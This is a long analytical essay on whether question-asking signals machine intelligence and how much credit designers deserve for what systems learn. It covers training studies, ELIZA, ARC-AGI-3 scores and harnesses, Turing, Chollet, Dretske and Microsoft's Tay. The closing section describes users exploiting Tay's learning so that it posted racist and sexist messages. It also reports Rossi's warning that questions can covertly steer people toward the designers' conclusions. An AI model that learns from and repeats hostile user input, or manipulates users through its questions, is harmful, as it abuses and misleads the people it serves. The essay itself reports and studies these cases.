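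Over a series of five questions, the trained students did better than untrained ones in the same setting. In mathematics, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeded was 7 to 11 percentage points higher on average, and in programming about 1 to 7 points higher. Trained students also matched the untrained students' final results with three fewer turns. However, the problems included all the necessary facts, so the students were asking only for help with reasoning, as a pupil might ask how to begin. Ambati and colleagues also fixed the number of turns, so the students never had to decide whether another question was worth asking.

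Training on AR-Bench was much less successful. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama models to imitate or prefer questions that had raised a progress score. The models trained by imitation never won the number game, and those trained on preferences did worse than models without this training in both the number game and the story puzzles. The choice of score may explain part of this. In the number game, it measured how closely a guess resembled the secret number, so a lucky guess could score higher than one that ruled out more alternatives. Scoring questions by later success avoids this mistake, though the two studies also used different tasks and models.

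### Large gains, but an early stop

The October 2026 study by Pranav M R and colleagues comes closest to training a model on the value of information. People who ask for a picture usually leave out details that matter to them. To imitate this, the researchers took long descriptions of photographs, hid 1 to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. Qwen3-8B could then question a simulated user who knew the full description but volunteered nothing. The model's reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in its final description.

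For each request, the training program scored 32 attempts against one another. A detail that the model could guess without asking would tend to appear in all 32 descriptions, so it gave no attempt an advantage. The training therefore favored questions that drew out details the model could not have guessed.

When the model could ask as many questions as there were hidden details, training raised the share of those details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it could ask no questions, the trained and untrained models recovered similar shares, 13.6% and 14.8%. So training made the model better at questioning users, but not at guessing what they wanted without asking.

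Its questions also became longer, by at least 20 words on average, and so did the answers. Some of the gain may come from questions that ask for more than one detail at a time. The gain is still useful to someone who wants the right picture, but the user has to do more work than the number of questions suggests.

The researchers then let the model decide when to stop, asking at most twice as many questions as there were hidden details. On average, it asked 1.9 fewer questions than there were details, even with a user who would answer everything. Another version, trained with simulated users who might lose patience, asked 4.8 fewer. Across these tests, letting the trained models choose when to stop lowered the share of details they recovered by 7 to 13 percentage points. The loss was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of questions, which suggests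 that the models lost details mostly by stopping too soon.

The trained models had no practice at deciding when to stop asking questions, because their training always fixed the number of questions in advance or let the simulated user end the conversation. When all the models could choose when to stop, the trained ones still recovered far more than the untrained one, because the untrained model rarely asked anything.

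In a study with 76 people, the training also helped with real users, not just simulated ones. Each person looked at a photograph, described it to the model and answered its questions for as long as they liked. With the trained model, they answered 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9, and the resulting pictures resembled the photographs more closely. But the people decided when to stop, so the study doesn't show that the model could have made that decision itself.

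### A limit of passive training or an unrewarded skill

An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that passive training can teach a model to ask, by having it imitate recorded questions. They first trained Qwen3-1.7B on conversations written by a language model that had been told a fact was missing, keeping only those that led to a correct answer. This raised Qwen3-1.7B's rate of asking from 0.66% to 71% and the share of problems it solved from 0.15% to 44%. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of problems solved to 74%.

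Practice helped, but most of the change in how often the model asked came from showing it conversations in which asking was right. This fits Lampinen and colleagues' finding that a passive learner can learn a strategy for investigating from a record that contains one. Language models' tendency not to ask for an obvious missing fact looks like a habit that training had not corrected, rather than a limit on what a model can learn from text.

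Whether a model asks depends on ability as well as habit. Before any of this training, and with reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B asked in 76% of the incomplete problems, while the 1.7B version asked in under 2%. The larger model may have asked more because it was better at detecting that a calculation could not be completed, not because its developers had rewarded it more for asking.

The evidence is weaker for harder kinds of asking. The training studies used a single missing fact, help from a teacher, or picture details that each earned some credit separately. None of these requires a model to find three facts that are useful only together, which is where the models failed on the logic problems. A developer could reward that skill too, but how much that would help is an open question, because the model would first have to find the right combination often enough to learn from it.

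The models in the studies of longer conversations also weren't taught when to stop asking questions, so their failure to stop at the right time is not yet evidence of a deeper limit. A fair test would let a model choose how many questions to ask, subtract a small amount from its reward for each one, and score the final result. If a model trained this way still stopped when another question would have improved its result by more than the penalty, a lack of reward would no longer explain the failure.

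## Whether asking questions is a reliable sign of intelligence

If training can take a small language model from almost never asking about a missing fact to nearly always asking, then how often a model asks may be a poor sign of its intelligence.

Asking could still be a marker of intelligence, as fever is of infection. The strength of a marker depends on how common the trait is among intelligent systems and how common it is among others. The first rate divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and it works like this:

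odds after seeing the trait = odds before × likelihood ratio

Asking questions is weak evidence of intelligence if many unintelligent systems also do it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of intelligent systems ask questions and so do 60% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 80/60, or about 1.33, so seeing a system ask a question would change even odds that it is intelligent to 1.33 to 1, a probability of 57%. Never asking would be stronger evidence. It would lower the probability from 50% to 33%, because 20% of intelligent systems and 40% of the others never ask. A trait found in 80% of intelligent systems and only 5% of the others would raise the probability from 50% to 94%.

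Seeing a system ask ten questions is little better as evidence of intelligence than seeing it ask one, because a system with a habit of asking will probably ask all ten whether or not it is intelligent. If the questions were independent pieces of evidence, ten of them would raise the odds that the system is intelligent to about 18 to 1.

Nobody knows how often intelligent and unintelligent systems ask questions. To measure this, researchers would need a collection of systems that people already agreed were intelligent or unintelligent. They can still look at cases where an unintelligent system asks questions or an intelligent one doesn't.

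### Questions without understanding

ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described in 1966, asked questions constantly. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for a keyword in the user's sentence, split the sentence into pieces, swapped the pronouns and put one piece into a template. "I am tired of this town" could become "How long have you been tired of this town?" Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can ask about almost anything without showing any knowledge of the world.

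ELIZA asked questions like a therapist's, but it didn't select them to get information it needed. Although it could store a phrase and repeat it later, it had no model of the user's life that an answer could add to. It would have treated a plausible answer, such as "since Tuesday", the same way as an impossible one, such as "since the Bronze Age".

People have made similar mistakes about animals. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) introduces an interview with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who argues that we lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. One topic is Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with his hoof. He was watching his questioners, who unconsciously changed their posture when he reached the right number, and he usually failed when the questioner didn't know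 the answer. Counting his correct answers would never have revealed this, so investigators had to create a situation in which arithmetic and watching people would lead to different results.

### What chatbots ask

Chatbots ask far more varied questions than ELIZA did. Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, sorted them by purpose. They call a question curiosity-oriented if it does one of six things:

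- seeks missing knowledge about the topic
- asks for a cause or an explanation
- opens up further possibilities
- asks the user to examine an assumption
- brings in another person's point of view
- imagines that circumstances were different

Machines ask other questions to get details of the task, clear up an ambiguity, settle the format or just keep the conversation going (for example, "Would you like me to continue?"). Questions that probe for private information or push the user toward an answer are a separate category.

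Borah and colleagues extracted about 310,000 possible questions from four public collections of conversations and had GPT-5-mini label them. The model discarded between a sixth and a third of the possible questions from each collection because they weren't addressed to the user, such as lines of dialogue in a story. They report that 17% to 28% of all questions were curiosity-oriented, but these percentages include the discarded sentences in the total. With those sentences excluded, their counts imply a range of 21% to 39%.

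To check the labels, three people read 260 examples. They agreed with GPT-5-mini's labels 87% of the time on whether a question was genuine and 92% of the time on whether it was curiosity-oriented. They agreed with each other slightly less often, 80% to 82% of the time, but all three read only 20 of the examples. The labels therefore seem reasonable, at least for telling the two broad kinds of question apart.

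In one of the four collections, OASST1, people wrote the assistant's replies. About 28% of their genuine questions were curiosity-oriented, compared with 21%, 29% and 39% in the three collections of chatbot replies. Since the human share falls within the chatbots' range, it may not be a strong marker of intelligence, unless the chatbots were as intelligent as the human writers. The comparison is rough, because the writers were acting as an assistant and answering different requests from the chatbots.

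Differences between models better support the idea that asking questions is a sign of intelligence. Of GPT-4's questions, 54% were curiosity-oriented, compared with 20% of a small Llama 2 model's. But the rate also varied widely by topic. In the WildChat collection, it was about 70% after a user had presented an argument. GPT-4 may simply have received more messages of that kind, and Borah and colleagues warn against treating the figures as a ranking. The models are also several generations old.

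Even a perfect count of curiosity-oriented questions would miss some of the best questions. "What format should I use?" counts as task management in this scheme, but the answer was very useful to the report-writing program, which had to choose between formats A and B. Asking users about their assumptions counts as curiosity-oriented, although the chatbot may have no use for the answer and may be asking to help the user think.

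### Questions that help the listener

In *The Maieutic Machine*, Francesca Rossi (2026) argues that AI systems should ask more questions of this kind. "Maieutic" comes from the Greek word for midwifery. Socrates compared himself to a midwife because his questions helped people bring out their own ideas. When someone asks an AI system what the right thing to do is, Rossi would like it to ask who will be affected, or what evidence could change the person's mind.

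A doctor who asks about a patient's mood wants to know the answer. Socrates might expect to gain no information from a question because he already knew the answer, but he could still succeed by getting the other person to notice something.

A question's helpfulness to the listener is weak evidence that the asker is intelligent. "Who will be affected by this decision?" could be just as helpful on a printed card, and some of ELIZA's users may have understood themselves better after talking to it. A question that fits one listener is better evidence. For example, a man might say lying is always wrong and then praise a friend for a kind lie. To notice this and ask him how he reconciles the two, a system has to keep track of what he believes.

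The listener's reaction isn't a reliable guide either. Borah and colleagues showed 50 people messages from users, each with a direct answer, an ordinary question and a curiosity-oriented question as possible replies. Participants mostly preferred the direct answer, although the curiosity-oriented question more often made them want to keep thinking about the topic. Rossi accepts that constant questioning would become frustrating. She also warns that questions can lead people toward conclusions that a system's designers prefer, and that people may notice this less easily than if a statement did the same.

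### Intelligence with nobody to ask

Some capable systems have no need to ask anything. In the board game Go, both players see the whole board and the rules never change. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. It looks ahead through possible moves, but the rules that determine where each move leads are built into it.

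Whether this makes it a false negative (an intelligent system that the marker misses) depends on what intelligence is. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, attributes superhuman play at Go to shortcuts based on memorization and retrieval. That fits the view of François Chollet, who co-founded the foundation, that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence.

Research mathematics is harder to dismiss in this way. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits its model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving a longstanding problem, the cycle double cover conjecture. According to the conjecture, any network that stays connected after losing any one link has a collection of loops such that every link lies on exactly two of them. The statement contains all the information a solver needs, and nobody could have told the model the answer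 before the solution existed, so a system that proved the conjecture without asking a question would not have missed anything.

A system's failure to ask questions is evidence that it lacks intelligence only if it was missing information it could have found. A good test would therefore withhold such information from every system and record how each one gets it, with or without words.

### Scoring exploration

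The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to do this. It consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, which object the player controls or how to win. The designers also left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so knowledge from books is little direct help.

A player completes a level by reaching its winning state. The designers wanted random key presses to succeed at most once in 10,000 attempts, although they allowed easier opening levels that introduce the controls. This limit reduces the number of mindless systems that pass by luck, as a useful marker requires.

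Completing the levels isn't enough for a high score. Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time, and the typical number of actions among those who completed a level became its human baseline. The system's score for the level, up to a cap slightly above 100%, is

level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 100 actions scores 1%. Later levels count for more because they require a better understanding of the game. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the total score and the last 5/15, so a system that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

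Pressing a key to see what it does counts as an action, just as a move toward the goal does. Suppose the baseline for a level is 20 actions. An agent that tests the keys for 5 actions and then wins in 15 scores 100%. One that tests everything for 40 actions before winning in 15 scores 13%. One that skips the tests and takes 60 actions to find the solution by chance scores 11%. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) analyzes this as a trade-off between speed and depth. The penalty for each action works like the penalty for bothering a user with a question.

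Thinking, on the other hand, is free. Only actions that affect the game count, however much computation the system uses to choose them.

### Scores and harnesses

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. The best official result in the revised paper is 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the best score in the original version was 0.37%, against a stricter human baseline. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of only 0.43% and 0.18% for two newer models. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%.

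GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%, because the foundation tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model each screen of the game, carries out the action the model chooses, and determines what the model can remember from one turn to the next. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. With the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own context management, Astra also kept its hidden reasoning between turns, and the software condensed the conversation when it became too long.

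Memory had already made a large difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's score. OpenAI found that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded its private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages from long games. It scored 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and a summary replaced the dropped messages. A model that can't remember why it took an action has to work out the game again on every turn, so a low score may reflect poor memory instead of poor exploration.

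This also makes it easy to compare the wrong numbers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still about eight times as high as Sol.

The 99.9% is nevertheless a real result. Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports, but not harnesses built around the benchmark. His foundation has shown why by releasing a program that replays people's moves and scores 100% on the public games without exploring anything.

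With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. At least in games like these, a current language model can learn what it needs to know in fewer actions than a typical person.

The foundation says it is "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The games have definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result, but neither is true of a patient with an unexplained illness.

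Practice may also have weakened ARC-AGI-3 as a test, since developers have known its format since March. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, said in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* that this pattern fits training on similar puzzles, though it can't show what data Anthropic used. The finding concerns Opus 5, so Astra may be different. But if practice lets systems score well on ARC-AGI-3 when they explore badly elsewhere, a high score is a weaker sign of intelligence.

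Researchers also disagree about what a low score means. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that leading models can read the screens well enough, because a handmade strategy raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game without changing the format. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception matters more than planning. Its system scored 16.53 on the competition's hidden games, where entries run on a single graphics processor without internet access. Both could be right, since a small system may have trouble reading screens that a large one reads easily.

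### What to look for in a question

A question is better evidence of intelligence if it asks for the information that is missing. Researchers can test this by giving a system the same case several times with a different fact removed each time. If the record of the woman who can't sleep leaves out her mood, the system should ask about her mood, and if it leaves out her other medicines, the system should ask about those. ELIZA and a clinic's printed form would fail because their questions don't depend on which fact was removed. To run this test, researchers must know exactly which facts are missing, as they do in MT-InfoSeek.

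How a system responds to the answer matters too. A system told that a pain is acute should choose a different examination than if it were told the pain is chronic. Researchers can test this by giving different answers to the same question and comparing what the system does next. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, a maze with guards, Astra had a tool for running code. It wrote programs that modeled the guards' movements and another that checked its predictions against what it observed. This is much stronger evidence of intelligence than asking a question, because the check could reveal an error in Astra's model of the game and lead to a correction.

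An intelligent system should also recognize when it doesn't need to ask. One that asks about every problem will question the complete ones as well as the incomplete ones. Qwen3-1.7B learned to tell the two apart fairly well, but only through practice on school mathematics, so even asking at the right time can be a narrow skill. Researchers would need to test that skill on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

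Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of intelligent systems would pass all three checks on unfamiliar problems and only 3% of other systems would. A pass would then raise the probability that a system is intelligent from 50% to 95%, while a failure would lower it only to 29%. Failing is weaker evidence because some intelligent systems, such as one that only proves theorems, may never have needed to learn how to ask.

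## How much of what a system learns is owed to its designers

Even if a system passes all three checks, it could still be unclear who deserves the credit. Its designers chose how it learns and what earns it a reward, and they may have trained it to ask questions in just the situations the checks test. Giving credit here means explaining where a skill or a question came from, not deciding who is liable if the skill causes harm.

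Doubts about whether a machine can originate anything are older than the electronic computer. In *Notes by the Translator* (1843), Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of the powers of the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". *Ada Lovelace* (2012), a notebook that reprints one of her notes, compares her work to software for hardware that did not yet exist.

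Her remark may mean that a computer does only what follows from its program and input, which is true of nearly every computer. Or it may mean that a computer does only what its programmers already know how to do, in which case a machine that learns could be a counterexample.

### Surprise and ignorance

Turing (1950) replied to Lovelace in the paper that introduced the imitation game. He thought the evidence available to her gave her no reason to expect originality from a machine, but that it didn't rule originality out. The Analytical Engine was universal, so with enough speed and storage it could have imitated any digital computer. If some digital computer can learn, Babbage's machine could have learned by imitating it.

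Turing answered the objection that a machine can never do anything really new by asking who could be certain that his own original work had not grown from a seed that a teacher planted. He thought that people who say a machine can never surprise us assume that anyone who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. But a person can know every rule of chess without knowing the best opening move.

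Surprising output proves little by itself. Turing wrote a short program that took one sixteen-digit number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict from its outputs what it would return for an untried number. The results would surprise people who hadn't read the program, even though Turing had written every step of it.

Turing's better argument starts from his suggestion to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it, which would take less work than programming an adult mind directly. Programmers normally try to keep a clear picture of what their machine is doing at each moment, but Turing expected that someone teaching a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of its inner workings, yet still able to predict some of what it does. A teacher can't have ordered the machine to do something in a way he doesn't understand, so Lovelace's remark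 is false on its second reading.

### A program that beat its programmer

By 1960, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program that learned to play checkers. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, explained how such programs work. People give the program a list of factors, such as pieces gained or lost and how freely the pieces can move. The program multiplies each factor by a weight, adds up the results and plays the move with the highest total. From time to time it stops playing and searches the record of past games for the weights most closely associated with winning.

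Suppose a captured piece has a weight of 3 and each available move a weight of 1. A capture that leaves the program with four fewer available moves scores 3 − 4 = −1, so the program chooses a quiet move that scores 0. If the program raises the weight of a captured piece to 6 based on the record, the same capture scores 6 − 4 = 2, and the program takes the piece.

Wiener reported that, after 10 to 20 hours of play, checkers programs could be markedly better at the game than the person who had programmed them. He concluded that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers".

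Samuel disagreed in a reply published the same year. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces a passage from it in which he insists that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. In his view, the machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel later wrote in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

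The two men could agree on how the program worked and still disagree about what counts as putting something into it. Samuel put in the factors and the rule for adjusting the weights, but the adjusted weights came from applying that rule to a record of games.

The design also explains the programs' main weakness. Wiener noticed that they were clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent. Most of them used the same strategy throughout the game, although a nearly empty board calls for a different one. With a single set of weights, more practice could only improve the compromise between the middle of the game and the end, so somebody had to change the design to remove the weakness.

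### Skill that developers can buy

A program that beats its programmer is not necessarily intelligent. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet describes an engineer who solves a puzzle from an intelligence test and writes the solution as a program. The program gets the right answer, but the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. Chollet considers such a program no more intelligent than the ink and paper that record a proof.

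Developers can also make a system more skilled by giving it more data. Suppose a driving program stores a million scenes, each with a good driver's response, and copies the response from the scene most similar to the current one. With ten million scenes, it would make fewer mistakes on ordinary roads. But it would judge similarity no better, so a flooded road unlike any stored scene would be as hard as before. Chollet argues that a lookup table like this could master any video game for which developers can generate unlimited examples.

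His real example is OpenAI Five, which practiced the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person, because people have to learn chess with abilities that also work elsewhere. A program may have acquired the same skill in a way that works nowhere else. People sometimes complain that critics stop calling a task intelligent as soon as a machine can do it. Chollet replies that these people confuse the process of intelligence with its product. The intelligence it took to build a chess champion was the researchers'.

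He therefore distinguishes two kinds of generalization, or success in new situations. System-centric generalization means handling situations that are new to the system, while developer-aware generalization means handling those that are also new to its developers.

For example, a program that sorts letters by date may never have processed one from a country that writes the day before the month. If it sorts such a letter correctly because its developer knew about this format and added a rule for it, the program has generalized in the first sense but not in the second. Chollet points out that the two senses are equivalent if we count the developer as part of the system.

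For a language model, we would also have to count the contribution of the people who wrote its training text. A model that solves a puzzle its developers have never seen may be repeating a solution from that text, so it deserves full credit only if the puzzle was also new to the writers.

In 2019 Chollet thought that deep learning systems resembled the table of driving scenes. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, suggest that this view is now out of date, even though developers knew the format of the games. His argument still applies, because a high score deserves more credit when the developers could not have prepared the system for the test.

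### Who decides what

Designers decide less in some kinds of training than in others. This is the usual division:

| Decision | Fixed data | Active learning from a pool | Reinforcement learning | Self-posed problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model design | Designers | Designers | Designers | Designers |
| Objective | Designers | Designers | Designers | Designers |
| Pool of data | Designers | Designers | Designers choose the tasks | Designers choose the type of problem |
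| Individual examples | Designers | System | Both | System |
| Order | Designers | System | Both | System |
| Stopping point | Designers | Designers | Designers | Designers |

In reinforcement learning, the designers usually set the task and the system produces the attempts it learns from. Absolute Zero also writes its own problems, but only of the kinds its designers chose and rewarded.

Designers contribute very different amounts to what their systems learn. The developers of a language model filter trillions of tokens but read almost none of them, so much of the credit for what the model learns from that text belongs to the people who wrote it. By contrast, a teacher who picks the two doses needed to identify a cut-off (a teaching dimension of two) has done nearly all the work of finding it herself.

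Turing noticed that rewards carry little information. A teacher who can only reward or punish gives the pupil at most one bit each time. Ten thousand rewards and punishments therefore carry at most 10,000 bits, about as much as 200 words of ordinary text at eight bits per character. A system that started from nothing and learned more than that must have got the rest elsewhere, for example by observing the results of its actions. Today's language models get much of the rest from pretraining.

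The top two rows and the bottom row are the same for all four kinds of training. Even when a system sets its own problems, its designers choose its objective and design, and decide when to stop training. But they can make all these decisions without knowing what the system will learn.

### Two copies with different first labels

The chemical that turns a liquid red can also show how design and history combine. Suppose it now does so at doses between 0.2 and 0.3 grams and between 0.7 and 0.8 grams, and leaves the liquid clear at all other doses up to 1 gram. Two copies of the same active learner must predict the color at any dose. Both start with the labels for 0 and 1 gram, which are clear. Each also receives the label for one randomly chosen dose. Copy A gets 0.25 grams and copy B gets 0.75 grams, and the liquid is red at both.

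The designers gave both copies the same rule. Wherever two neighboring tested doses have different colors, the learner tests the dose halfway between them and repeats this until every such gap is smaller than 0.001 grams. It assumes nothing changes between two neighboring doses of the same color.

Copy A first tests 0.125 and 0.625 grams, and the liquid is clear at both doses. It then narrows down the edges of the red window around 0.25 grams, which takes 18 tests in all. It never tests a dose between 0.625 and 1 gram, because the liquid is clear at both ends of that range. Copy B mirrors this search, finding the upper window in 18 tests and never testing a dose between 0 and 0.375 grams.

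Each copy classifies 90% of doses correctly, to within a fraction of a percent. But A predicts that the liquid is clear at 0.75 grams, B predicts that it is clear at 0.25 grams, and they disagree on a fifth of all doses. Neither copy marks its answers as uncertain, because its rule gives a definite answer for every dose in the untested range.

The designers' choices explain what the copies have in common. Both locate the edges of one window precisely, and both can overlook a second window because their rule ignores gaps between doses of the same color. The copies differ because of their histories. A's first label led it to ask about low doses, and the answers led it to ask more about them.

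Passive learning would probably have erased this difference. Suppose the two copies had started with the same differing labels as before, but had then both received the same 100 random doses. The chance that none of these doses would fall in a given window is 0.9^100, or less than 1 in 30,000, so both copies would almost certainly have found both windows. Because each copy chose its own questions, a small chance difference in their starting labels led to a lasting difference in what they know.

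No fixed percentage of A's error comes from its design or its history, because how much a system's history explains depends on its design. Suppose the designers add a second rule that makes the learner, after finding its edges, test the middle of the largest remaining gap a few times. A would then find the upper window within four more tests, and B would find the lower one just as quickly. The first label would no longer affect whether a copy finds both windows.

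### A programmed urge to explore

Someone who sides with Samuel could object that both copies looked for changes of color only because their designers told them to, so every question they asked was the designers' own. *Machine Intentions* sets out a more general argument that a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's, even when its behavior surprises the designer, because the machine gets its intentions from what the designer wanted. The paper introduces this argument as one that AI researchers have good reasons to dispute.

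The designers decided what kind of question their system would ask, but the particular questions depended on its earlier results. Copy A asked about a dose of 0.297 grams because the liquid was red at 0.25 and clear at 0.344. Copy B followed the same rule and never asked about that dose, so the rule alone doesn't explain why A did. The designers could not have worked out A's question without testing the chemical themselves.

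Turing thought that some readers would find the idea of a learning machine paradoxical, since the rules of a machine should describe everything it will ever do. He answered that the most basic rules stay fixed, while learning changes other rules that hold only for a time, and he compared this to the Constitution of the United States. The people who wrote the Constitution settled how Congress passes laws, but they didn't write today's laws on air travel.

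The objection is right about some systems, such as a clinic's printed form, whose designers wrote every question on it. Many systems fall between that form and a system that writes its own problems. We can compare them by how many of their questions someone could have listed from the design alone.

A more modest version of the objection is that even if A's question was new, only the designers cared about the answer. That could be true, since nothing in the example suggests that A wants to know anything in Friedman's sense. But where an urge came from doesn't settle whether a system has it, as the human case shows.

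### Evolution as a designer

Nobody chooses to be born curious. If Oudeyer is right that curiosity helps organisms solve problems with rare rewards, natural selection may well have favored it. Yet the credit for asking why planets move in ellipses goes to people, not to natural selection. If every question that arose from an outside drive belonged to the source of that drive, no human question would belong to the person who asked it.

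Turing compared the development of his child machine to evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection. He noted that, unlike evolution, this process isn't limited to random changes, because it is guided by an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness and think of a change that would correct it.

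Designers can claim more credit than evolution for what a system asks, because they have purposes and natural selection does not. An engineer who builds a system to be curious about alloys because her company sells them can claim credit for the direction of its research. Her claim is limited, however, like that of parents who give their daughter a microscope hoping she will take up biology. They share the credit for her interest, but not for the question she asks about something odd in a drop of pond water.

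Chollet uses the same comparison to set a demanding standard. When people today handle situations that no human met during our evolution, he counts this as developer-aware generalization. He notes that human bodies evolved for running on the African savanna but can also climb Mount Everest and play basketball, and he thinks human minds are general in the same limited way. So evolution's role in human curiosity shows that a system can have an inherited drive and still ask its own questions, but not that any given machine does. A system whose curiosity works only on the kinds of problem its designers had in mind would fall well short of the human case.

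### What learning adds to design

The American philosopher Fred Dretske thought that learning differs from both engineering and evolution in a way that affects where credit belongs. He began his argument, in *Explaining Behavior*, by distinguishing two kinds of cause. When a room gets cold and a thermostat turns on the furnace, the cold is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is whatever explains why the thermostat responds to cold by turning on the furnace rather than ringing a bell.

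In a simple thermostat, a metal strip bends as the temperature falls, so its shape indicates the temperature. An engineer connected the strip to the furnace for that reason. The fact that the strip indicates the temperature therefore explains the thermostat's behavior only by explaining why the engineer made that connection.

When an animal learns, no engineer connects its internal states to its movements. Suppose a young bird eats a striped caterpillar, gets sick and from then on turns away from stripes. A brain state indicated stripes when the bird got sick, and it came to control the bird's movements because it had indicated them. On Dretske's account, the state thereby acquired the function of indicating stripes, which makes it mean stripes, and its meaning now helps explain the bird's behavior. He didn't think the same was true of an inborn reflex. Natural selection explains why birds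 with the reflex exist, but that explanation doesn't depend on anything the state has indicated during this bird's life.

Dretske's argument also applies to a network that diagnoses skin conditions. Suppose one unit in the network is active when a mole has an irregular border. Training strengthened the link from that unit to the diagnosis "malignant" because the unit had been active for photographs with that label. On Dretske's account, what the unit means therefore helps to explain the network's diagnoses. If a dermatologist had programmed the link instead, the diagnoses might be the same, but her knowledge would explain them. The unit's meaning can play this role even if the network never asks for anything, since training on a fixed set of photographs also shapes the network's connections through its own history.

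Critics reply that the unit's meaning doesn't explain why training strengthened the link. Suppose doctors had photographed every mole with an irregular border beside a ruler, and no other mole with one. The unit would then be active whenever there was a ruler, and training would have strengthened the link in the same way whether the unit meant "irregular border" or "ruler". Particular photographs, labels and errors caused the change, and they fit both meanings equally well. So the structuring causes seem to differ from the meanings that Dretske's account requires.

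A defender could say that the unit means something vaguer, such as "irregular border with a ruler", until the network encounters a case that separates the two. Asking would help, because the network could request a photograph of an irregular mole without a ruler. Its history would then favor one meaning over the other, though other meanings would remain possible.

Copying raises another difficulty for Dretske's view. Developers install the same trained weights on thousands of computers, most of which took no part in the training. If a state's meaning can explain behavior only in the machine that did the learning, it explains the diagnoses on the original computer but not on the copies, although all of them would give the same diagnosis for any given photograph. The view is more plausible if the learner is the set of weights, wherever it runs. All the copies then share one history up to the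 moment of copying, and their histories can differ afterward if they go on learning.

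## Who answers for what a system has learned

In March 2016 Microsoft put Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter, and within a day took it offline because it was posting racist and sexist messages. Tay's website said the chatbot would get smarter the more people chatted with it, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour and talks about what went wrong*. Some users took advantage of this. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay first parroted offensive remarks and later generated its own.

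Microsoft's designers had decided that Tay would learn from strangers, the strangers supplied the abuse, and the program turned it into new posts. A company spokesperson first blamed a coordinated effort by some users. The next day the head of research, Peter Lee, said that Microsoft was "deeply sorry" (Vanian, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, 2016). In the apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (Microsoft, 2016), Lee still described an attack by users but accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing it.

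Nobody at Microsoft had written or wanted those posts, so it isn't obvious why the company should answer for them. Lee's reason was that Microsoft should have known better.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually say that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about what she was doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the second condition with John, who presses a button on the wall of a fitness center. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse.

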